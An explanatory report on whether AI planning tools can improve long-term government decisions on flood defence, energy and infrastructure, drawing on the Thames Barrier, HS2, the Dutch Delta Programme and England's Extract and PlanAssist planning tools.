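# Can AI planning tools make long-term government decisions on climate and infrastructure better than existing institutions?

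## What role would AI play in long-term government planning?

Long-term government planning means deciding where and when to build things such as flood defences, power lines and towns, and how people may use the land around them. Many of these are long-horizon decisions, meaning public choices whose main effects arrive decades later and which are hard to reverse. Existing institutions such as ministries, regulators, planning authorities, expert bodies, courts and elected assemblies make or check these choices. Some researchers and policy institutes now propose using AI planning tools regularly in this work. The tools use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They forecast, simulate, search for plans, or draft and check planning documents. The proposals range from help with paperwork to something close to a partner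 in government.

### An example: the Thames Barrier

The Thames Barrier is a row of ten steel gates, each weighing 3,300 tonnes, that closes the river in east London when a very high tide threatens the city. It will eventually need to be replaced or reinforced. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the barrier, lists seven options in its current guidance, *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Engineers could upgrade the existing gates, with or without four new flood storage areas on the marshes. They could build a new barrier at one of two sites further downstream. Or they could add a second set of gates and a set of locks at the existing site or either of the new ones, so that ships can pass while the river is shut.

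The agency wants to choose by 2040, because design and construction take many years and the new system has to work by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. Four of the seven options have nearly the same estimated costs and benefits. The options with locks cost too much to justify under present sea-level projections, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whatever it picks now.

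In its first full review of the plan, the Environment Agency brought the deadline for choosing forward from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole programme from 2023 to 2100, including a replacement barrier, will cost about £16.2 billion, roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials expect to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060, for at least £20 billion. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's summary of that report, *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*, notes that the barrier's original design life ran only to 2030. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that the gates are closing more often than anticipated. If the new figures hold, the barrier alone will cost more than the agency's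 estimate for the whole programme, and a choice made in 2040 will leave ten to twenty years for design and construction instead of thirty.

All this depends on how far the sea will rise. A Met Office and University of Bristol study, summarised in the university's *Urgent cuts to global greenhouse gas emissions needed*, projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around the UK by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. Its "reasonable worst-case", which includes ice-sheet processes that scientists still dispute, is more than 15 metres by 2300.

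Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations like this, where experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of outcomes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

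Some invented figures show why the missing probabilities matter. Suppose an upgrade costs £5 billion and is enough if the sea rises slowly, but leads to £30 billion of damage and emergency building if it rises fast. A large new barrier costs £15 billion and works either way. If the probability of a fast rise is *p*, the upgrade costs £(5 + 30*p*) billion on average, which is less than the barrier only when *p* is below one third. Two experts who put *p* at 20% and 50% will recommend different projects from the same engineering data.

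Under a third plan, the government spends £1 billion on land, carries out the upgrade, and builds the large barrier only if measurements show a fast rise early enough.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if it rises fast | Largest excess over the cheapest plan in the same future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade only | £5bn | £35bn | £20bn |
| Large barrier now | £15bn | £15bn | £10bn |
| Upgrade, hold land, build later if needed | £6bn | £21bn | £6bn |

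The third plan has the lowest average cost of the three, 6 + 15*p*, for any *p* between about 7% and 60%, although it is not the cheapest in either future. The two experts can therefore agree on it while still disagreeing about future sea levels. It is an adaptive plan, which fixes some actions now and ties later ones to what people observe. The real Thames plan is also adaptive, and monitoring can change the timing of its phases, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The weakness of such a plan is that it depends on early warning. If warning of changes in the ice sheets comes too late, the land will still be empty when the water comes in, which is one reason the Met Office and Bristol researchers want closer monitoring of the ice sheets.

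### Four kinds of tool

Document tools use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write, reason and use other software. A large project generates more consultation replies, environmental studies, contracts and permits than most officials can read in full. A document tool can sort the replies by topic, find the clause in an old permit that blocks a new road, or draft a section of a report for an official to correct. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), a position paper from University College London, mentions Redbox, a British government tool for ministerial paperwork, and cites a 2024 report that 37% of UK departments were using AI in some form. English planning offices have also begun to use document tools.

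Forecasting systems use past records to estimate what comes next, such as tonight's water level at Woolwich or a suburb's electricity demand in 2035. They fit a rule that links earlier conditions to later results, using many cases in which both are known. They work best when records are plentiful and the future resembles the past. The quality of forecasts can determine which plans are feasible. The Environment Agency, for example, says its flood storage option would need more reliable flood forecasting than it has now. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, a risk that Pérez-Ortiz raises. If planners expect growth in one district and build substations there, developers will build near them.

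A simulation works out consequences step by step from equations or rules. The Met Office and Bristol team, for instance, fed sea-level projections into a flood model to count the people at risk. Integrated assessment models, another example, combine models of the climate and the economy to compare policies. Detailed simulations can be very slow, so researchers can use machine learning to build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. They run the simulation perhaps several hundred times with different inputs, train a program on the inputs and results, and then use the program to estimate results for new inputs. An emulator can test thousands of plans in the time the simulation takes to test one, but it reproduces the simulation's mistakes and becomes unreliable for conditions far outside those it was trained on.

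Programs that search for plans go further and propose what to do. They need a list of permitted actions, a way to predict the results of each (often a simulation or an emulator), and an objective, which is a numerical score to raise or lower. The program repeatedly changes a plan and keeps the changes that improve its score. Reinforcement learning is a version in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulation, to choose actions that raise the score. It can produce a rule for acting as events unfold, such as when to start building given the sea level so far, rather than the single fixed schedule an ordinary search might give.

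Governments already use computers to search for plans. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and balances Britain's electricity system, is drawing up a national plan for where to put power stations, wind farms and storage over the next 20 years. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs* describes a model that searches for the lowest-cost combination that meets demand, cuts emissions and keeps supply secure. NESO calls this economic modelling and does not claim it is AI. Every program of this kind takes no account of what its objective leaves out. According to the FAQs, for example, the model does not directly include the cost of balancing supply and demand from moment to moment, so NESO's planners have to deal with it in a later exercise.

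### From clerk to decision-maker

How much influence these tools have depends on the job an institution gives them. A tool has the least influence as a clerk, when it sorts, summarises and checks papers, because an official can correct most of its errors by going back to the originals. It has more influence as an analyst, when it answers questions such as how often a flood barrier will close in 2045 if the sea rises by 30 centimetres. Officials still choose the questions, and they can ask a second analyst.

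A planning partner is an AI system whose analysis regularly shapes official plans while humans keep the formal decision. It might suggest options nobody had asked about, warn that a deadline looks too late, or narrow a thousand possible schemes to a handful. Narrowing the options carries more power than it may seem to, as NESO's procedure shows, although people as well as models shape its results. The operator prepares six versions of the energy plan in a confidential report, the Energy Secretary selects one, and the public can comment only after that. The minister makes a real choice, but only among six versions, so much of the decision is made when they are drawn up.

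An AI decision-maker, the level above a partner, is a system whose output takes effect without a person choosing it. Software can already do this for small, fast, repeated actions in a power network. For choices on the scale of the Thames Barrier, the serious proposals give AI no role beyond partner, at least formally.

### The case for a planning partner

The Tony Blair Institute's *AI for Climate* (March 2026) makes one of the fullest recent arguments for such a partner. The institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, campaigns for governments to adopt AI, so the paper is best read as advocacy, but its diagnosis still deserves serious consideration.

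The institute argues that Britain plans its move to net-zero emissions in pieces, even though the pieces now depend on one another. Electric cars change how much power a street needs, heat pumps change when it needs it, and the location of a housing estate determines how its residents will travel for decades. Yet a council that wants to add car chargers, a neighbourhood heat network or a large battery must consult several bodies one at a time. The local network company checks the grid connection, the highways authority checks access, environmental bodies review the effects, and each funder wants its own business case. These bodies don't share a current picture of demand, land and climate risk, so constraints turn up late, sometimes after the council has committed the site. Careful work within one department cannot fix this, because no department is responsible for combining the plans.

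Here the institute sees the opening for AI. A system that combined everyone's data could show where new homes, chargers and heat pumps will overload the same substation, and let planners try a different order of building before anyone digs. The savings would come mainly from timing and location. Total electricity demand will rise in any case, but the peaks in particular places drive much of the cost of new cables. To make this possible the institute makes five recommendations:

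- The energy department defines a core set of climate data with common standards, and the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), the government's infrastructure authority, keeps a single model of the national system.
- The housing and local government ministry sets standards for councils' digital models, so that these feed into the national one.
- The two ministries develop standard planning tools whose results councils can cite in their statutory Local Plans and officials can cite in business cases.
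- The science and technology department pays for a lasting national platform for data and computing, which builds on an existing research facility.
- Regulators write data-sharing into the rules that govern network companies' prices, and central government helps councils to meet the standards.

The institute cites the queue of projects waiting to connect to the electricity grid as evidence of failure. In 2025 the queue was over 750 gigawatts, and some waits approached six years. The figure was right at the time. PV Tech's *UK's grid reform separates viable projects from zombies*, a trade press report, gives 756 gigawatts for February 2025 and adds that speculative "zombie projects" made up a large part of the queue. But by the time the institute published, the grid operator, NESO, had dealt with much of the problem. In December 2025 it announced that it had dropped its first-come, first-served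 rule (NESO, 2025). It had assessed about 3,000 applications for readiness and fit with national targets, moved 283 gigawatts of generation and storage forward, and held back more than 300 gigawatts.

That episode supports the diagnosis better than the remedy. The queue had grown tenfold in five years under a bad rule, and fixing it took about two years of work with governments, network companies and the regulator, so coordination was indeed poor and slow. But a better rule relieved the queue. In its announcement, NESO does not credit AI with any of the improvement, and it warns that thousands of kilometres of new lines are still to come. The institute concedes that many of its reforms would help without AI. Shared data and common assumptions are useful even to a planner with a spreadsheet, so if Britain adopted the whole package and planning improved, it would be hard to tell how much of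 the gain came from machine learning.

There is also a tension in the proposal over who would be in charge. The paper promises that AI will not replace the judgement of policymakers, planners or regulators, and that NISTA's model would not override their decisions. It also wants AI-generated insights to be "not advisory but operational". These positions are compatible if "operational" only means usable. Good analysis often arrives too late, or in a form that a planning inquiry cannot use, and standard tools would fix that while leaving planners free to disagree. But the institute also refers to evidence that decision-makers are "able – and required – to rely on". An official who must rely on a model's output still signs the decision, but has much less room to judge. The paper does not settle whether such an official could depart from the model, or how much justification that would take, and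 these questions matter more than the assurance that nobody is being replaced.

The single national model would stop departments from wasting money by working from incompatible assumptions, but it would also remove disagreement between models, which is useful information under deep uncertainty. When the IPCC prepared its emissions scenarios around 2000, it used six different integrated assessment models and declined to name a most likely scenario. NISTA should run its model under many sets of assumptions, but every run would share any errors in the model's structure, and so would the plans of every body that relied on it.

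Researchers who study planning under uncertainty tend to want a looser approach. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes a method that starts from many possible futures and several competing aims, then looks for actions that hold up reasonably well across them. Its proponents expect it to help people deliberate, not to pick the best decision for them. Pérez-Ortiz similarly wants AI to complement policymakers' judgement, with ways for people to inspect the inputs, question the assumptions and try alternatives, so that nobody accepts the output without question. Part of her case rested on AI's lack of common sense and reasoning in 2024, which is a weaker argument now. She also argues that choosing among futures means weighing values and building consent. A better forecast does neither, so this argument does not depend on how capable the software is.

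Others fall between the two camps. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 8,500 academic publications and concluded that AI could improve environmental decisions, but warned of bias, unequal access and AI's own environmental footprint. Google DeepMind funded part of that work and employs two of the contributors. Bertrand Badré, who runs an investment firm, and Saurabh Mishra, who runs an AI company, are hardly neutral either. Yet in their opinion piece *The AI we need for sustainable infrastructure* (Eco-Business, 2026), they support pooling data, as the institute does, but reject the idea of AI as a "centralised oracle", preferring specialised tools that learn from past projects what causes delays and cost overruns.

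### What "better" would mean

People who say that AI would plan better can mean different things. The most obvious test is outcomes: fewer flooded homes, lower emissions, a reliable grid. It is also the hardest test to apply to long-term decisions, since nobody will know until about 2070 whether London chose the right barrier. Studies therefore report simulated outcomes, which are only as accurate as the simulation. Cost is easier to measure, provided that the total includes the data, the computers and the staff who check the results. Speed means the time from a problem to a decision and then to a finished project, and it can conflict with getting the answer right. For the energy plan, NESO and the energy department chose to rerun the modelling with newer data, and delayed the final version to autumn 2027.

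Robustness to surprise is how well a plan performs in futures that its makers thought unlikely, and the last column of the table above gives one measure of it. A plan with the lowest expected cost can still do badly on this measure. The simple upgrade has the lowest average cost of the three plans when the probability of a fast rise is below about 7%, but if the fast rise happens, the upgrade costs £20 billion more than the large barrier would have.

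Fairness concerns who gains and who is left exposed. On the marshes of the outer Thames estuary, the Environment Agency accepts that floods will become more frequent, because better defences there would protect very few properties for the money. A search program that maximised avoided damage per pound would probably make the same choice, and might also favour expensive streets over poor ones unless someone added a constraint to prevent this. Legitimacy is separate from fairness, and depends on whether the people affected had a say, can find out the reasons, and can challenge the result. NESO's survey of more than 9,000 people and its 40 focus groups make its energy plan more legitimate, but the confidentiality of the report on the six pathways makes it less so.

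A claim that AI does better also needs a baseline, the plan or method the tool is compared with. Current practice, with all its delays and outdated rules, is the easiest baseline to beat. An AI system built in 2024 to rank grid projects by readiness would very likely have outperformed first come, first served, but NESO's new rule, an ordinary reform, did so too. Comparing a tool with the best current practice is therefore a harder test, and more useful to a government choosing whether to spend money on AI or on ordinary reform. For flood defence, this means testing the tool against an adaptive plan like the one for the Thames, and for energy, against a least-cost model that planners already run.

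Neither of those comparisons shows how well officials perform when they use the tool. For that, researchers have to compare AI-assisted officials with unassisted ones on the same task. The nearest evidence Pérez-Ortiz cites comes from forecasting, where one study found that people's accuracy rose by 23% when a language model helped them, though she notes that other work was less encouraging. Forecasting studies use questions that researchers can score before the study ends, so the results may not apply to long-term questions such as the sea level in 2070. Assistance can also do harm through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A tool that outperforms officials on its own may add little when they use it, or even make their decisions worse, and only a trial with real officials would show whether it helps.

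## How well do existing institutions make decisions that last for decades?

The results of most long-term decisions won't be known for decades, so researchers check sooner whether large projects met their planners' promises on cost, schedule and benefits. These measures test forecasting and construction more than judgement, since a railway can open on time and on budget even if a different route would have been a better choice. But a government that misjudges the cost of every option is unlikely to choose well among them.

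### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher who studies large projects, keeps what is probably the biggest collection of such results. It covers more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, told Mind Tools (2023) that a little under half of the projects finished on budget, about 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and fewer than 1% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. In a newer count of more than 22,000 projects, about 0.5% kept all three promises, according to Alexander Budzier of Oxford's Saïd Business School in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

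In these shares, a project that ran 2% over budget counts the same as one that cost three times its estimate, so the size of the misses matters too. For major infrastructure, cost overruns of about 50% after inflation are common, and those above 100% are not rare. Social Science Space's *What you should know about megaprojects and why* (2023), a summary of Flyvbjerg's work, lists overruns of 1,900% for the Suez Canal and 1,600% for the Scottish Parliament building, which are among the worst. Forecasts of demand and benefits are commonly wrong by 20% to 70%. A demand error can do more harm than a cost error of the same size, because the government pays for a cost overrun once, while a road or railway with too few users falls short of its expected benefits every year it operates.

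In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester examined 2,062 public projects built between 1927 and 2013. They found that benefits fell short of forecasts on average, and that projects with large cost overruns also tended to have large benefit shortfalls, according to the trade-press account in ENR's *Study*. This contradicts an old defence of optimistic planning, which holds that planners underestimate both costs and benefits, so the errors cancel out.

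*Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* notes that Flyvbjerg's database is not freely accessible, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Simulations in the same paper also suggest that errors this large do not prove that the projects did more harm than good. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost £100 million and bring £300 million of benefits. If it costs 50% more and its benefits are 30% lower, it still brings £210 million of benefits for £150 million. The database also includes Olympic Games and a space telescope, so its headline shares are only a rough guide to flood barriers or power lines.

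### A current example: High Speed Two

High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. In May 2026 the Department for Transport put its cost at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. After adjusting for inflation, that is roughly double the department's 2020 estimate, an increase of £36 to £37 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). The department now expects the full line to open between 2040 and 2043, 3 to 13 years later than it expected in 2020. The auditors name changes in scope, underestimates, and inefficient work as the main causes.

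The department also estimates that, had it known today's costs when work began in 2020, it would have expected 30p to 40p of benefits for each pound spent, which it classes as poor value. Yet it estimates that finishing the line will bring £1.50 to £6.40 of benefits per pound. The figures differ because the second leaves out everything already spent (£46.8 billion by March 2026, including money for a cancelled northern section) and takes into account the costs of cancelling, such as making half-built sites safe. The first estimate is therefore the right one for judging the 2020 decision, and the second for deciding whether to stop now.

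This arithmetic gives the promoter of any large project a reason to keep the early estimate low. People only have to accept the estimate until so much has been built that even a much higher cost may not justify stopping. The auditors do not accuse anyone of doing this with HS2, but the incentive exists whether or not anyone acted on it.

### Failures of information and failures of incentive

Poor decisions have two kinds of causes. In a failure of information, decision-makers do not know something that would have changed their choice. In a failure of incentive, somebody knows it or could easily find out, but gains by ignoring it, hiding it or blocking the decision. Flyvbjerg's overview *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites his earlier paper *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, whose title reflects much the same division.

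HS2 suffered from poor information as well as optimism. The UK government told Parliament in a written statement that HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, did not know accurately how much work it had done or how much remained. Ministers also cancelled the line north of Birmingham after HS2 Ltd had signed a contract for trains. The trains must now use older stations there, which are too small for the planned pair of 200-metre units, and a single unit would have fewer seats than the trains already running on that route. Good planning software should be able to show ministers this kind of consequence before they cancel a line.

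Incentives are harder to document, since few people admit to them. According to Social Science Space's summary, one of Flyvbjerg's conclusions is that there is a "culture of misinformation" about costs, schedules and benefits. Elections add another pressure. Hashemi points out in *How to get government to think long-term* that politicians want to win the next election, which is never far away. A minister who secures land for a barrier that opens in 2070 has to fund it in this parliament, but somebody else will get the credit when it opens.

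Local opposition can be rational. In *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter to parliament, the Dutch infrastructure minister explains that protection against the sea benefits the whole country but burdens some regions and industries more than others. A district that loses farmland to a wider dyke has good reason to resist the plan and may have the legal means to delay or stop it. Split responsibilities can also delay or stop a project, even when nobody objects. At Euston, HS2's planned London terminus, four projects share one site, and in 2023 the National Audit Office found that no body had the authority to make trade-offs among them.

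A better model directly helps only when decisions go wrong for lack of accurate information. Suppose an AI system estimates that a railway will cost £90 billion instead of the official £45 billion. This could change the transport minister's decision if the minister had believed the official figure, but officials who already suspected the truth and preferred the lower number can set the new estimate aside. An accurate forecast also won't calm a homeowner on the route, who may object more strongly on learning how long the noise will last.

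Forecasts can change incentives when somebody outside the project makes them public. If a promoter claims a project will cost £45 billion and an independent estimate is £90 billion, the promoter has to explain the gap to Parliament, the press and the Treasury. If the forecasters later publish how accurate both figures were, repeatedly estimating too low damages the promoter's reputation. Britain has moved some way in this direction. According to HS2 Ltd's *HS2 project update*, the new HS2 estimate uses costs from five years of construction, an independent panel checked it, and the government published it as a range on the advice of an outside review. But the estimate came six years after work began, when stopping had become expensive.

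The reply therefore works only if the forecast is independent and published before the decision. Neither condition requires AI. A cheap, accurate model would make it easier to check many more projects, but a department that could suppress a consultant's estimate could also suppress the model's.

### Reference class forecasting

The best current practice for estimating costs is a simple method called reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost from the record of similar finished projects. Planners usually price each component and add a margin for the problems they can imagine, but the record of past projects also includes the cost of problems nobody foresaw.

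Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the method in three steps. Forecasters choose a class of comparable finished projects, work out how often those projects overran and by how much, then use that distribution to adjust the new estimate. For British roads, they used a class of 172 projects. The overrun was at most 10% in 40% of those projects and at most 32% in 80% of them.

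Suppose engineers estimate that a new road will cost £500 million, and that the road is typical of its class.

| Budget | Addition to the engineers' estimate | Chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|
| £550 million | 10% | 60% |
| £660 million | 32% | 20% |

The government cannot determine from the record which budget to set. A finance ministry that can absorb a few overruns might accept the smaller budget, while a council that would have to close libraries to pay for an overrun needs the larger budget. But both know the risk they are taking, which they could not learn from the engineers' single figure of £500 million.

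The UK Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that planners have since used it in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland, and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calling it the most important single piece of advice for more accurate forecasts. Wide use doesn't prove that it improves results. HS2's 2020 estimate, made sixteen years after the Treasury adopted the method, was still far too low. Adding 32% would have covered less than half of the later increase, although a railway needs its own reference class, which would probably give a larger addition.

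The method also depends on having enough similar projects. There are thousands of roads but few storm surge barriers, so a forecaster pricing a new Thames Barrier must either use very few projects or include dissimilar ones. Contractors may also be tempted to spend the reserve if the budget is generous. And the method predicts what a project will cost but doesn't show whether it should be built. Still, it needs only a list of past projects and some percentages, so it is the right baseline for any machine-learning system designed to warn of overruns.

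### How adaptive plans work

Planners can compare a project's costs with those of past projects, but no earlier century is comparable enough to help them predict sea level in 2100. The best current practice for dealing with sea level is an adaptive plan. It identifies the threshold at which the present defences will no longer be good enough, and the lead time needed to plan and build their replacement. Planners regularly monitor how close the threshold is and hold reviews at which they can change course.

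Planners must commit to a project when the sea level reaches the threshold minus the rise they expect during the lead time. Suppose a town will need large pumps once the sea has risen 40 centimetres, the pumps take 20 years to plan and build, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year. The town must commit when the rise reaches 20 centimetres. If the rate then doubles, the sea will reach the threshold in 10 years and the pumps will arrive 10 years late. Planners can make such a delay less likely by committing earlier, but they may then build something they don't need for decades. Researchers have begun to test whether a learning algorithm can set such rules better than people do.

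#### Thames Estuary 2100

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes several possible sequences of flood defences for London, called pathways, with rules for switching between them as climate projections change. The agency checks the plan's indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

The first full review found two changes that a plan tracking only the sea level would have missed. Sea levels were rising at about the rate that the 2012 plan had assumed, so the Environment Agency saw no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the barrier was closing more often. The agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050, because higher walls would let more high tides pass safely without a closure. The existing defences were also deteriorating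 faster because of climate change, although most were still in good condition, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* (2021).

Adapting leaves some places less protected from river flooding. To keep the barrier available for tidal surges, the Environment Agency will no longer use it to lower the Thames beyond Teddington, in west London, when heavy rain swells the river. Its *West London Communities project* is now looking for other ways to protect the people affected.

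The Environment Agency also doesn't control much of the remaining work. Under the timetable in its *What needs to be done across the estuary*, councils must agree plans for their riversides by 2030, and the owners of defences east of the barrier must raise or rebuild them by 2040. Good monitoring can show that the work is needed sooner, but it can't ensure that riverside landowners will fund it.

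#### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme brings together the Dutch national government, provinces, municipalities and regional water boards under an independent commissioner. Its partners review their strategy every six years, according to the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Herijking Deltaprogramma* (2025).

In 2019 the infrastructure minister and the commissioner started a research programme on sea-level rise, which finished in June 2026. The researchers avoided arguments about climate scenarios by studying fixed heights, from half a metre to five metres, whenever these might occur. New scenarios can therefore move the dates without undoing the engineering work. The minister's letter to parliament gives these thresholds:

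| Rise in sea level | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Only pumps can push surplus water out to sea at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam |
| 0.6 m | Storm surge barriers close more often, which disrupts shipping |
| 0.8–1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer lake, depends on pumps too |
| 1.0 m | 60% of the main flood defences, over 2,100 km, must be higher and wider than in 2050 |
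| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood protection still works technically |

The Dutch will first replace their largest barriers when the structures reach the end of their design lives, from 2070 for the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam and from 2080 for the Oosterschelde barrier, according to the Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026). Before then, they must choose the water level at which the barriers close. The barriers will close more often if operators keep the present level, while raising it will require taller dykes behind the barriers and expose people living outside the dykes to higher water. The researchers put off the choice between open, closable and dammed river mouths for another 100 to 150 years, unless the sea rises faster or other developments force it sooner.

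The six-yearly review, published in September 2026, concluded that continuing on the present course is not an option. Co Verdaas, the delta commissioner, wants the Netherlands to at least double its spending on water, currently about 1% of national income (just over €11 billion a year), and to start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*). Some farmers may have to change their crops because salt water is spreading inland.

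The minister's confidence about a three-metre rise concerned flood protection, so this does not contradict it. The National Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts progress towards the 2050 goals at 82% for flood protection but only about 10% each for fresh water and for climate-resilient land use, though the two lower figures have a wide margin of error. Dykes have a legal standard and established owners, while saving water and moving crops require thousands of people to change what they do.

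Delivery has also been poor on the simpler measures. The Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined the first phase of the freshwater plan, from 2015 to 2021, in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of the measures ran late, and those in the main water system were three years late on average. The phase cost €513 million instead of €365 million, although the minister had regarded these measures as the easy ones. Continuous measurement of the flow in a branch of the Rhine was four years late, and an adaptive plan needs this kind of data.

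The auditors found that measures often stayed on schedule when the minister shared the cost and involved regional authorities early. These steps seem to address bad incentives more than missing information. Software cannot take them, although it might help officials see which regions need the money first.

### What independent advisers have changed

The Delta Commissioner has more standing than most advisers because he leads the Delta Programme, reports every year and makes public recommendations to the cabinet. In September 2025 the cabinet accepted his advice to begin a study of long-term funding, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2025). The programme expects to receive about €29 billion for its measures between 2015 and 2050, but they are expected to cost about €38 billion. Only the government and parliament can close this gap, although the commissioner can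 use his independence to publicise it.

British advisers and auditors have done more to change how HS2 is run than to control its cost. By February 2026 the Department for Transport and HS2 Ltd had carried out 45 of the 124 recommendations they had accepted from several reviews, and they expected to finish all but one of the rest by spring 2027. The department set up a decision-making body at Euston three years after the National Audit Office reported that there wasn't one, but the body still had no permanent chief executive in June 2026. In 2025 the government also simplified approvals for its largest projects, and HS2 Ltd and others told the auditors that decisions now take less time.

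Advisers inside government have less influence over decisions, and their influence is hard to measure. James Ancell, who ran the UK Cabinet Office's team for studying the long-term future, told Hashemi that the team graded its own reports. A report that nobody read got a D, while one that led to some action, even just a meeting, got an A. Ancell acknowledged that the team could only try to make a convincing case that its work had mattered, because so many other things contribute to any decision.

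## What do the AI tools already in government use do?

Most AI planning tools that governments use today work with documents. England is trying them on routine cases such as home extensions, and a US national laboratory has tested them on the environmental studies that large federal projects need. The published results are mostly about time saved and draft quality.

### Extract: turning old maps into data

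Suppose a homeowner in Camden, in north London, applies to build an extension. The planning officer must first find out which restrictions apply to the site. The house may be in a conservation area, where new building should respect the area's historic character. The council may have issued an Article 4 Direction, which removes an owner's usual right to make certain changes without permission. A Tree Preservation Order may protect a sycamore next door. Many councils keep their records of these restrictions as scanned paper documents, some of them decades old.

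The Incubator for AI (i.AI), the UK government's applied AI team, built Extract to turn such documents into digital records. Every council in England has been able to use it since June 2026. The tool finds the map in a scanned document and uses street names, roads and buildings to place it on a modern map. It then traces the protected area or marks the trees, and converts the tracing into coordinates. An officer checks the draft record against the original document and corrects any errors before exporting it.

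i.AI tested its own tool. In *Extract evaluation*, the team compared Extract's output for 413 documents with records that people had made by hand. It counted a traced area as good if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 80%. For a tree order, at least 80% of the trees and wooded zones had to be close to the right place, which for a single tree meant within 10 metres. Drafts that pass should need only minor edits. From this sample, i.AI estimated how often Extract would succeed across England:

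| Type of document | Drafts that should need only minor edits |
|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 81–89% |
| Tree Preservation Orders | 58–72% |
| Article 4 Directions | 40–58% |
| All three types | 59–72% |

Extract did best on conservation areas because their documents were often newer. It often fails on faded maps with no road names and on farmland with few landmarks. It can also give different results for the same document. When i.AI ran the whole test three times, Extract produced at least one good draft for about three-quarters of the documents. i.AI concluded that the tool is "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that officers must review every record.

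The team estimated that making a record by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours. Extract produces a draft in about two minutes, but the officer then has to check and correct it, so the overall saving is 40–55%. The government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (June 2026) uses this estimate to say that Extract "is expected to" save the average council about 255 hours out of more than 500.

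Judging by the evaluation's numbers, this saving seems to happen only once, although *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (2026), by Owen Larter and David Thacker of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes it as yearly. The average council has 560 to 680 of these documents, and at 50 minutes each, converting them all by hand would take a little over 500 hours. After that, only new and amended orders would need converting.

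The benefit for the Camden application depends on whether anyone has converted the right document. When i.AI wrote its evaluation, councils had published only 20–25% of these records on the national planning data platform, though many had put records online elsewhere. A blank space on the digital map may therefore mean either that no restriction applies or that the restriction hasn't been added to the map.

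### PlanAssist: drafting the officer's assessment

Once the officer has the application and the site's restrictions, PlanAssist can help assess the proposal. The government announced the tool in June 2026 under the name Augmented Planning Decisions. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Faculty, a British AI company, are developing it with the government under an £8.2 million contract.

Larter and Thacker describe four tasks that PlanAssist does. It puts the site information on one screen and points out gaps in it. It finds the national and local policies that apply, provisionally assesses whether the extension complies, and cites the passages so that the officer can check them. It summarises the neighbours' letters. Finally, it drafts the officer's report, including the reasons and any conditions. According to Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, it also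 recommends whether to accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. The officer can change or overrule the recommendation, and the tool keeps a record of each step. The recommendation goes beyond clerical work because the officer starts from a proposed answer.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) chose the developers by asking bidders to build working prototypes, which planners and other experts assessed. Testing began in May 2026 with Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). The ministry said then that it would extend the trial to nine more councils if the prototype showed clear benefits.

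In October the government chose twelve councils, including Bristol, Newcastle, Westminster and Cumberland. Urbanist Architecture, a firm of architects, reports in *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) that they are joining in three groups for a 12-month trial on live applications. The government wants to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, but councils will not have to use it.

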